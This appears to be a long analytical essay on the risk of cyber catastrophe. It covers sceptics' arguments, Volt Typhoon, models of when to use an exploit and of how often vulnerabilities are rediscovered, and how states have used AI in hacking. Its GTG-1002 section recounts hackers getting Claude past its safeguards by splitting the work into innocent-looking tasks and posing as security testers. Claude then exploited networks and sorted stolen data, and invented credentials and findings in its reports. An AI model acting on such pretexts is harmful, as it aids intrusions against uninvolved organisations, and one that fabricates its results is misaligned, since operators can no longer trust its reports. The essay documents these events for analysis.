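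In the SolarWinds operation, Russia's foreign intelligence service also used a software update. The update reached about 18,000 customers, but the service spied on only a small fraction of them and broke nothing.

The Colonial Pipeline attack came closest to what Panetta had described, at least for the United States. The criminals got in with a stolen password to an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. Their ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, infected office computers, and the company shut the pipeline itself as a precaution. Petrol stations across the south-east ran out of fuel. The company paid a ransom of $4.4 million. US officials said they had no evidence that the Russian government was involved.

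Many analysts expected Russia to open its 2022 invasion of Ukraine with crippling cyberattacks. Russian hackers disabled Viasat's satellite internet service about an hour before the troops crossed the border, disrupted government and bank websites, and released several data-destroying programs, but the damage was limited. In April, Ukrainian defenders stopped another Sandworm attempt on the power grid. In October, according to the security firm Mandiant, Sandworm caused an outage. Missiles that Russia fired at Ukrainian cities and power stations the same day did much more damage.

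None of this comes close to a cyber Pearl Harbor, but ten years without a disaster is weaker evidence of low risk than it may seem. If the chance of a disaster had been 5 percent a year, the country would have had a 60 percent chance of getting through the decade without one. At 20 percent a year, that chance would have been 11 percent, and at 50 percent, about one in a thousand. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view in 2012 that a disaster was imminent, but only weak evidence against the view that one was possible.

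### Why sceptics expected less

Thomas Rid, a political scientist, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* that an act of war has to be violent, political and a means of forcing an opponent to do something, and that no known cyberattack had been all three. He classed the known attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. One of his main cases was Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. The Wilson Quarterly (2012) summarises his view that Stuxnet looked like the start of a new era but also showed how hard such attacks had become, because its makers needed superb intelligence about the target and probably a great deal of money.

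A blackout that kills 200 people is a disaster whether or not it meets Rid's definition. In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, Gartzke (2013) asked a more useful question: what would an attacker gain? Suppose a state threatens to stop a city's water pumps unless it gets a concession. To be believed, it has to show that it can reach the pumps, and the city will then find the flaw and fix it. If the state stays anonymous, nobody knows whom to give the concession to. If it attacks without making a threat, the pumps will be running again before long, so it gains little unless it uses the interruption to do something else, such as invade. Japan, for example, followed its attack on Pearl Harbor by conquering much of South-East Asia. Gartzke concluded that cyberattacks would mostly help countries that were already strong.

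His argument explains well why states have rarely used cyberattacks for blackmail. But it should not reassure a country that might fight a war with a strong opponent, because that is when he thinks cyberattacks are worth making.

Maschmeyer's explanation concerns what hackers are able to do. Because they depend on flaws in somebody else's system and on staying hidden, they face a trade-off between three things:

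- speed, the time from starting an operation to producing an effect
- intensity, meaning how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches
- control over the target system and over what happens to it

Improving the speed, scale or control of a cyber operation tends to worsen the other two. Hackers in a hurry learn less about the target and make more mistakes. If they break into more systems, one of the victims is more likely to notice. If they take care to avoid detection and unintended damage, they need more time and usually have to settle for fewer targets.

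The Ukrainian cases fit this fairly well. The power cuts were intense but took 19 and 31 months to prepare. NotPetya took only six months and did enormous damage, but it spread out of control and brought sanctions and criminal charges against Russian officers. Sandworm's next attack, BadRabbit, used much of the same code with safeguards against uncontrolled spread. It took twelve months to prepare and reached about 200 targets. Maschmeyer (2022) later added in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, a reply to a critic, that cyber operations become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

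The theory rests on five operations against one country, four of them by the same group, so the trade-off may not hold in general. The October 2022 outage also fits the theory less well. Mandiant estimated that Sandworm had been inside the control system for at most three months, so this attack was much faster than its earlier ones on the grid.

Lawson granted, for the sake of argument, that hackers could bring down infrastructure, and asked whether society would then collapse. He compared the forecasts to those of air-power theorists in the 1920s, who thought modern countries were so interdependent that sudden bombing would paralyse them. Bombing was terrible, but it did not bring the quick victories they predicted. He also argued that stories of doom push governments towards military and centralised solutions when they should be helping people and organisations to recover on their own.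 Panetta's speech only partly supports this. He argued for a larger military role, but he also called for basic security at water plants, which would help whether or not a catastrophe came.

CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* argues that September 11 and the long fear of nuclear war have taught Americans to expect extreme outcomes that do not match how their opponents plan. RUSI's *AI and Cyber* (2025), by Tom Johansmeyer, argues that warnings about AI are exaggerated in the same way and often rely on words such as "could" and "may." That complaint was fair in early 2025, when there were few real cases to cite, but there are now dozens.

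### Restraint, better defence and Volt Typhoon

Supporters of the warnings reply to this record that states could have done worse but chose not to, for fear of retaliation. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes a disagreement between optimists, who point out that no cyberattack had provoked an armed response, and pessimists, who think states have been edging towards a cyberattack that kills people. If fear of retaliation is what has prevented a catastrophe, one could happen as soon as a government stops being afraid.

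Maschmeyer thinks the difficulty of cyber operations explains the low level of harm better than restraint does. He is probably right about Ukraine since 2022, because Russia has fired missiles at power stations there and is unlikely to have scruples about hacking them. The war is much weaker evidence about attacks on the United States, which neither Russia nor China has been fighting.

The other reply is that defence improved, perhaps partly because of the warnings. Ukraine is good evidence that defence improved. Its engineers restored power faster in 2016 than in 2015, and in April 2022 its defenders stopped an attack before it cut off power. It is impossible to tell whether American officials' speeches prevented anything, and the bill Panetta wanted failed, which makes it harder to give his speech much credit.

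The best evidence for restraint emerged in May 2023, when Microsoft and the cyber agencies of the United States and its allies described a Chinese state hacking group called Volt Typhoon. The group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam, where the United States has large military bases. In February 2024 the US agencies reported that the hackers had kept access to some victims for at least five years. They mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on the machines, rather than malware that might give them away.

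Many of the victims had little worth spying on, so the agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical systems in a major crisis or war with the United States. China denied responsibility, but the Wall Street Journal later reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in December 2024 and linked them to American support for Taiwan.

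Volt Typhoon's intrusions are strong evidence that states are interested in disruption. They fit Gartzke's prediction that cyberattacks would accompany a war, and they mean that a year without damage is weak evidence of how much damage is possible. They don't show how well an attack would work. Sandworm spent fourteen months learning to operate the Ukrainian equipment after it got in, and the blackout it caused still lasted only six hours. Volt Typhoon has had longer, but nobody outside China knows whether it could keep a grid down for three days.

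### Which limits were limits of labour

Several of the obstacles these attackers faced came from a shortage of skilled people and time. Sandworm needed months to move from office computers to control systems and more than a year to understand them. Its 2016 malware failed because of an error that a second careful programmer might have caught. An AI agent that reads technical manuals, maps networks and checks code could shorten this work and make such errors less likely. Volt Typhoon's method also takes patient manual work on each victim, which limits how many small water companies a team can watch.

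Maschmeyer describes the trade-off between speed, intensity and control as applying at a given level of resources. If skilled work came to require far fewer resources, attackers could gain all three together, though improving one further would still mean giving up some of the others. He anticipated part of this in 2021, writing that AI might improve control over large attacks by helping to map networks. He also expected AI to help defenders detect intruders, and thought the trade-off would remain.

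Other obstacles had little to do with labour. A faster hacker cannot stop an engineer from driving to a substation and closing a switch by hand. Breaking into more systems still gives more victims the chance to notice. Some information about a plant is not on any network, and a team that wants to be sure of damaging a machine may need a copy to practise on. Attackers would also still face the problem Gartzke described, of making a threat without revealing the flaw it relies on, although an attacker with a large supply of flaws could reveal a few and have others left to use.

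Cheaper labour would mainly let a state keep access to more systems and prepare its attacks more thoroughly, but it would not reduce the risk of retaliation.

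## 2014 to 2022: models of when to attack and when to patch

Volt Typhoon kept access to some American networks for at least five years without doing any damage. The group may have feared retaliation, but it may also have been waiting for the right moment, since an intruder who can disrupt a system only once has a reason to save the opportunity. Between 2014 and 2022, researchers built simple mathematical models of such timing decisions, first for attackers and then for defenders. Most of them wrote before AI agents could carry out intrusions, but their results depend on quantities that AI could change, such as how soon someone else finds the flaw an attacker plans to use.

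### When a state should use an exploit

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, imagined a state that has a way into a rival's computers and decides each year whether to use it. If it does, the victim may notice and close the hole. If it waits, the victim may find and fix the flaw anyway. Their calculation uses five quantities:

- *s*, the stakes: what the state would gain by using the exploit this year. The state knows this year's stakes, but for later years it knows only how likely each level is.
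- *w*, the discount factor: what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now.
- *S*, stealth: the chance that the exploit will still work next year if the state uses it now.
- *P*, persistence: the chance that it will still work next year if the state leaves it alone.
- *V*, value: everything the state can expect to gain from the exploit over time if it chooses its moments well.

(The letters *s* and *P* had other meanings in the earlier calculation of a defender's exposure.)

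A state that uses the exploit now gains *s*, and with probability *S* it still has something worth *V* next year. Its total is *s* + *wSV*. A state that waits gains nothing this year and has *wPV* to look forward to. Using the exploit is therefore the better choice when

*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is what the state gives up by acting now. It is small if the exploit would probably still work after being used, or if it would probably stop working soon anyway.

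The value *V* depends on how choosy the state is. Suppose it acts whenever the stakes reach some threshold, which happens with probability *q*, and the stakes are then *G* on average. Then *V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*, which gives

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

In this example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, with *w* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.5. The table gives the value at each threshold of an exploit that tends to last (*P* = 0.9) and of one that does not (*P* = 0.6).

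| The state attacks on a roll of | Value if *P* = 0.9 | Value if *P* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 6.36 | 6.36 |
| 2 or more | 6.80 | 6.23 |
| 3 or more | 6.98 | 5.77 |
| 4 or more | 6.76 | 4.95 |
| 5 or more | 5.91 | 3.74 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 2.11 |

With the lasting exploit, the state does best to wait for a roll of 3 or more. The rule gives the same result, because its threshold is 0.9 × 0.4 × 6.98, or about 2.5. With the short-lived exploit, the threshold is about 0.6, which is lower than any roll, so the state attacks every year for as long as the exploit works.

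Faster patching lowers persistence, which makes a stockpile of exploits less valuable, in this example by about 9 percent, but also gives the owner a reason to use them sooner. The chance of an attack in the first year rises from two in three to certainty. The stockpile loses more value if faster patching also makes an exploit less likely to survive its first use. In Axelrod and Iliev's own version, stealth is always half of persistence, and the same drop in persistence cuts the value by a quarter, from 6.52 to 4.87, while the threshold falls only from 3 to 2.

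Defenders who start a large patching campaign should therefore expect some attackers to strike sooner. This is a reason to watch networks more closely during the campaign, but not to patch slowly, because the attacker's total expected gain still falls.

A die represents international politics poorly, because most years are uneventful and a few matter enormously. Axelrod and Iliev also considered payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With those payoffs, the owner of the lasting exploit should wait for a 16 or a 32, which comes up about one year in three, while the owner of the short-lived one should attack at anything above 1. They warned defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by what happens while the stakes are low. Volt Typhoon fits this model well, because stolen passwords can work for years, open sabotage would give the hackers away, and a war over Taiwan would be a rare event with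 very high stakes. But a state held back by fear of retaliation would behave the same way.

Axelrod and Iliev applied their reasoning to real cases. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges, relied on four zero-days, so it was unlikely to stay usable for long. It was also stealthy enough to escape detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high, so they concluded that its makers were right to use it at once. Their example of bad timing was China's decision to stop exporting rare-earth minerals in 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released him within three days, but then Japan, the United States and others paid for mines elsewhere, and China could not use the same threat again.

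These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. Nobody had measured stealth, persistence or stakes in advance, and an analyst who chooses the numbers afterwards can make almost any decision look sensible. Iran's attack on Aramco, which was hasty and easy to detect, fits the theory only if the stakes for Iran were high. The calculation also treats each year's stakes as independent, although crises usually build up over time, and it leaves out the defender's response.

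To estimate persistence, Axelrod and Iliev cited a finding that only 3 to 5 percent of serious flaws in Chrome and Firefox were independently rediscovered over three years, and concluded that persistence for such flaws was close to 1. They also expected that if more people hunted for flaws, exploits would become cheaper, stop working sooner and be used earlier. How much sooner they would stop working depends on the rate of rediscovery, which later research estimated to be higher.

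### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery matters as much to defenders. If no attacker would ever have found a flaw, fixing it prevents no attacks, and the patch may show attackers where to look. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that much of the work of finding flaws might be wasted for this reason.

He considered a researcher who finds a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting it leads to some damage, *C*, because attackers learn of the flaw and many people are slow to install the fix. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is a probability *p* that an attacker also finds the flaw and exploits it secretly, causing extra damage *D* before the public finds out and *C* follows as usual. Otherwise there is no damage. Reporting is better only if *p*(*C* + *D*) is greater than *C*. If secret attacks would do half as much damage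 as public ones, for example, *p* has to be above two-thirds.

Rescorla then looked for signs that flaws were running out, using a US government database to follow four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. The rate of discovery did not clearly fall in any of them as the software aged. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, the chance that an attacker will find any particular one is tiny. Even on the reading of the data most favourable to reporting, finding half of the flaws would take roughly three years. He wanted to shift effort from finding flaws towards recovering from attacks and installing patches faster, but he thought research on finding flaws automatically might well be worthwhile.

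Critics attacked the assumption that people find flaws at random. In a mailing-list discussion that June, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that experts in a field tend to think alike, and that in his experience they found the same bugs. Rescorla conceded that the question was open and needed more study. The first evidence favoured the critics. Ozment (2005) went through Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that just under 8 percent of the flaws had more than one credited discoverer, according to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017). In his dissertation, Ozment also found that the discovery of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD was slowing, as one would expect if the flaws were running out.

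Two larger studies appeared in 2017. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined records of more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016, which they obtained from a private group they called BUSBY. They estimated that an exploit and the flaw behind it survived for 6.9 years on average before somebody else made the flaw public. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the stockpile in a typical year and 0.87 percent in a typical 90 days.

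Herr and colleagues instead counted serious flaws that at least two separate parties had reported to the software's maker:

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

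The studies differ most over short periods. Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws, at least ten times RAND's figure.

Much of the difference comes from which flaws each study counted. RAND's exploits came from professionals who wanted flaws that would stay secret and often searched by hand. Many public bug hunters use fuzzing, feeding a program junk data until it crashes, which tends to turn up different flaws. The makers of the browsers and Android also pay for reports, which attracts more people to the same code.

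Both sets of figures have weaknesses. RAND had usable dates for only 127 exploits and has not published the data. Its annual figure may also understate how quickly new exploits die, because a quarter of those 127 died within about 18 months. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND had measured how often flaws become public, while critics of government stockpiles worry about other spies finding them in secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, an exploit seller, said that in his experience the average life was closer to one year.

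Herr and colleagues corrected their work within months. Some of the duplicates they had counted for Chrome came from Google's own testing software reporting the same flaw twice. They also withdrew an estimate that the rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The remaining errors probably make their rediscovery rates too low, since people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL credited only one of them in its records.

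RAND's figure is probably the better guide to how long a spy agency's carefully chosen exploits will last, while the higher rates probably better describe what happens when many people search popular software with similar tools. Of the 287 serious flaws on record for Android in 2016, outsiders would also have found about 17 at a rediscovery rate of 6 percent, and about 63 at 21.9 percent.

### Whether similar AI models find the same flaws

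These rates come from human researchers and older testing tools. Attackers and defenders who use AI models of similar ability may find the same flaws more often. Herr and colleagues counted it as rediscovery when two parties found a flaw with the same tool, and noted that attackers are likely to pick up any widely available tool. Ablon and Bogart thought that researchers who used the same techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones.

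Overlap should be greatest for the flaws that are easiest to find, which include some of the most severe. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a forum post about the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found, argues that severe flaws tend to be superficial and easy to spot for anyone reading the right part of the code. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that AI will clear up the obvious flaws first. If so, overlap should start high and fall as the easy flaws disappear.

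Overlap may also be lower, because large programs have many places to look and two runs of the same AI model may search different files. A state that cares about one brand of pump controller can also spend far more on searching it than a defender checking thousands of products.

It would help to have two AI models search the same program separately, then compare the flaws they find. Suppose the first finds 100 flaws, the second finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second model has then rediscovered 40 percent of the flaws the first found. If the searches were independent, the program contains about 200 flaws (100 × 80 ÷ 40), by the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If both models tend to find the same easy flaws, the true number is higher, and 40 percent is a poor estimate of the rediscovery rate for the flaws that neither has found.

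High overlap would help defenders with early access to a frontier model, because they would fix the flaws attackers were about to find. It would also shorten the life of secret exploits, which by Axelrod and Iliev's rule gives states a reason to use them sooner. With low overlap, exploits would last longer and early access would protect defenders less.

### What a lead is worth

Even with complete overlap, defenders benefit only from the patches they install before attackers catch up. Suppose they have a lead of *L* months. They need *d* months to find the flaws and write the fixes. After that, a constant fraction of the remaining unprotected systems installs the fixes each month, so that a system waits *t* months on average. When the attackers catch up, the share of systems protected is

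1 − exp(−(*L* − *d*)/*t*)

where exp means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. If *L* is no longer than *d*, the share is zero. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| | Six-month lead | Three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 2 months, *t* = 3 months | 74% | 28% |
| Fixes ready in half the time (*d* = 1) | 81% | 49% |
| Installation in half the time (*t* = 1.5) | 93% | 49% |

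Halving the lead cuts the protected share by more than half, because finding and fixing still take two months, which leaves only one month for installation. When the lead is short, speeding up finding and fixing helps defenders as much as speeding up installation, but when it is longer, faster installation helps more. The lead of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured over open-weight models in mid-2026 would protect between 49 and 81 percent of systems under the assumptions in the first row.

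Real results would probably be worse. Some equipment never receives patches, and if that were true of one system in five, the 74 percent would fall to 59 percent. Attackers can also study a patch as soon as it appears, after two months in this example, rather than wait until they can find flaws themselves. Systems that are patched late may therefore be in more danger during the lead than before it, which was Rescorla's original worry. His argument is weaker if attackers would soon have found most of the flaws anyway.

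### How attack and defence grow with investment

AI could also lead both attackers and defenders to search more for flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked who gains when both sides invest more. They treated the attacker's chance of success as a function of both sides' investment, in ground invasions and in cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws. In both cases, increasing investment helped the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high.

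An invented example shows how this can happen. A program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender search it separately, each with the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
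| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When both sides search very little, the attacker usually finds nothing. More searching helps the attacker at first, because the defender still misses many flaws. Once both sides find nearly everything, few flaws are left for the attacker to use. In this example, AI that raised both sides' chances of finding a flaw from 10 to 50 percent would make the program less safe, and AI that raised them from 50 to 99 percent would make it much safer. Nobody knows where most real software falls on this scale. The safer outcome also requires that flaws can run out, which Rescorla's data gave reason to doubt, and that programmers do not add new flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones.

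The example also assumes that every flaw found is fixed everywhere. Suppose both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, but each patch has a 74 percent chance of being on the target's computer, as with the six-month lead above. The attacker's chance of getting in is then about 95 percent, instead of 9 percent. A nearly perfect search therefore does little to protect a water company that is several patches behind.

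Lohn and Jackson, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), modelled the race between patching and exploitation in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022). They found that better discovery of flaws could help attackers more than defenders. Their main aim was to show that such calculations could inform policy, so their results are better read as comparisons than as forecasts.

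If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30 percent more computers would be exposed after 100 days than without AI, according to CSET's summary. This is because attackers can use an exploit immediately, while users take time to install patches. If users adopted patches five times faster, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities would fall by about 25 percent. The summary also gives a drop of "400 percent" in the number of computers exposed on day 100. A count cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so this presumably means a drop to a fifth or a quarter of the original number. CSET concluded that technology for installing patches faster was more likely to bring large benefits than technology for writing them.

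## 2023 to 2025: the first state intrusions run with language models

CSET and others modelled the effect of AI on attack and defence when there was little evidence that states were hacking with it. The first detailed evidence came on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups. The groups had been using language models, which produce text and computer code, as research assistants. By September 2025 another group was using a model to carry out most of an intrusion.

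### Models as assistants

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes what each group used the models for:

| Group | Country | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Reading up on satellite communications and radar; simple scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea; drafting phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware; understanding publicly known flaws |
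| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Phishing emails; web code; ways to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Researching companies and security tools; scripts; translation |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Questions about intelligence agencies and individuals; translating technical papers; fixing code |

An ordinary office worker might ask for most of this. When Salmon Typhoon asked for help with code that looked malicious, the model refused. Microsoft had seen no significant attack that used the models it monitored, and concluded that the hackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool." OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reached a similar conclusion. In earlier tests with outside security experts, GPT-4 had added little to what hackers could already do with public tools that did not use AI.

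This is good evidence about those five groups, but Microsoft was tracking 160 state groups at the time, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could see how hackers used models they had downloaded. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to call its models harmless, although Google's threat researchers reached much the same conclusion about hackers who used Google's models.

### Two British forecasts

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published two forecasts between 2023 and 2025. The NCSC uses fixed terms for probability, so readers can check how accurate its forecasts were. "Unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent, "a realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 percent and "almost certain" means at least 95 percent.

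The first, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, appeared in January 2024 and covered the next two years. It predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the number of attacks and the harm they did, mainly by improving methods that hackers already used. Novices would gain most, because AI could write convincing phishing emails for them. Even the most capable states would get only minimal help with moving from machine to machine inside a network, and more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI.

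The second, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed in May 2025. Attackers were already exploiting newly announced flaws within days, and NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly shorten that time further. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, so skilled hackers would have to stay involved. It saw only a remote chance that all defenders would have AI tools by then, so a large share of systems would fall behind. If defences did not improve, there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

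### Would AI favour attackers?

*Tipping the Scales*, published by CNAS in September 2025, made the fullest argument that AI might come to favour attackers. At the time AI had not done much for attackers or defenders. The Pentagon's senior information security officer had said in March 2024 that he was looking for ways to use AI in cyber defence and not finding many. A CISA trial in July 2024 found that some AI tools for detecting flaws didn't help analysts enough to justify the time spent learning them.

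The paper first argues that searching systems with AI costs defenders more than attackers. An ordinary virus scanner costs almost nothing to run on one more computer, so a defender can run it everywhere. A frontier model costs money each time someone uses it, and it does better the longer it runs. Suppose a thorough AI search of one system costs $1,000. A hospital group with 5,000 systems would need $5 million to search them all, and would have to search again whenever the software changed. An attacker who needs only one way in could pick 20 systems and spend $20,000. If the attacker searched ten times as thoroughly, they would spend another $180,000, while the hospital group would need another $45 million to keep up.

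CNAS acknowledged that the price of a given level of AI ability had been falling at least tenfold a year. That would cut the hospitals' bill to $500,000 after a year, but by then the attacker might be using a better and more expensive model. The argument is stronger for custom-built systems and for mistakes in one organisation's network setup than for popular software, which its maker can search for flaws once on behalf of every customer.

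The second argument is that AI could automate an entire attack. CNAS calls cyberattacks "tactically fast but operationally slow." The final commands take seconds, but Sandworm's first attack on the Ukrainian grid took 19 months to prepare. A state therefore has to guess long in advance which systems it will want to disrupt, then maintain its access to them, as Volt Typhoon did. If AI cut the preparation to days, a government could choose its targets shortly before an invasion, which would make cyberattacks more useful in war and might make striking first more tempting. Automation could also make intruders harder to catch. Defenders often notice the messages hackers exchange with the machines they have broken into, and these messages helped investigators establish how far the SolarWinds intrusion had spread. An agent that needed no instructions could operate without exchanging such messages.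 All this depended on future models, since CNAS thought existing ones had only begun to show these abilities.

Finally, AI tools make mistakes, and these often harm attackers less than defenders. If a hospital's defensive tool wrongly shuts down its network, patients may suffer, whereas an attacker whose tool fails can usually try again. This mainly helps attackers who don't mind causing disruption. A spy has more to lose from a clumsy attempt because it may alert the victim.

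The argument that AI favours defenders rests on speed and scale. An AI system can respond to an intrusion immediately, while malware may spread before human staff finish reading the first alert. It can also watch a whole network around the clock. Defenders can pool data and share tools openly, which is harder for attackers because they have to work in secret. CNAS found this argument strong and expected AI to help defenders slightly more than attackers in the near term. It spent more pages on the attackers' case because a shift in their favour would do so much damage, and said the evidence for such a shift was not necessarily stronger.

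### The AI Cyber Challenge

A month earlier, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had produced some encouraging results for defenders. Teams built systems to find and fix flaws, without human help, in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025, which lasted about 143 hours. Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on real ones.

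DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and fixed 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and a successful task cost about $152.

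These figures count against CNAS's argument about cost. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the seven finalists spent $359,000 in all and analysed 54 million lines of code, which comes to about $6,600 per million lines. Most companies that make widely used software could afford that. However, 32 of the 48 scored tasks concerned a recent change to a program, and checking a change usually takes less work than searching the whole program.

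In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the systems' code and the competition's logs and found that reliability explained most of the gap between the teams. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because its system kept working throughout. The second- and third-placed systems became less effective partway through, probably after running out of disk space on one very large program. The last-placed system ran out of memory early on. Most of its submissions before then were demonstrations of a single flaw, of which it sent more than 1,200.

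Most teams got more than three-quarters of their patches right, but one got only 32 percent right and another 23 percent, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks. At 23 percent, the people who maintain a program would receive more than three bad patches for every good one, and checking them all could take more time than the good one saved. The competition did not test the installation of patches, which CSET had found to matter more than writing them quickly. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become free to download, so attackers can get them too.

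### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered the hacking campaign run with Claude, and in November it published its findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group, which Anthropic called GTG-1002, had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic had confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, though some news reports said the group had breached all 30. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, contacted affected organisations and informed the authorities.

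The hackers chose the targets and built a control program that divided each operation into small tasks. Claude carried these out using mostly free, widely available security tools. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude looked for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through the victims' networks and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

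Humans made decisions at a few points, approving the step from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator accounted for at most 14 percent of the time in these examples, which fits Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

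That estimate leaves out the work people did to build the control program. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system. He also estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. If he is right, AI mainly saved labour, and the group still needed at least one person who knew how to hack.

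Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, presented public information as important discoveries and sometimes invented data. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign fits the NCSC's expectation that skilled hackers would have to stay involved, but it fits less well with the January 2024 forecast that AI would give even the best hackers minimal help inside a network over the next two years. The NCSC's doubts about full automation held up until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although no state was behind that intrusion.

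### The attribution to China

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its full report gives no reasons. Klein gave some to CyberScoop. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets would probably interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

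The overlap with known groups is the most persuasive of these reasons, but outsiders have not been able to check it. The working hours are weak evidence because they would fit many people in China with no connection to the state, and a careful group could imitate them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) later used the weaker wording "suspected state-sponsored" for the campaign. The attribution is plausible but relies almost entirely on one company's account.

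### Objections from security researchers

Anthropic published none of the technical traces that security companies normally release when they report an attack, such as the internet addresses the hackers used. Others use these traces to look for the same activity in their own networks. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a researcher known as djnn complained that very little of Anthropic's report was verifiable. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said it contained no intelligence that defenders could act on.

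Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had agreements. This partly answers Beaumont, since some defenders did get something to work with, but it does not help anyone else judge whether the account is true. Publishing the traces would have been possible in principle, since the security firm Volexity had published technical traces the month before in a report on another suspected Chinese group that used language models.

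Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic had also emphasised that the tools were ordinary. It claimed that the new part was a model combining them with little supervision. This matters even if every technique is old, because if one operator can do the work of ten, attackers can use familiar methods on many more victims, including small organisations that have never learned to detect them. Jen Easterly, who thought Anthropic deserved credit for the disclosure, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary software could have done just as well. Without that information, Klein's figure of ten people is only an informed guess.

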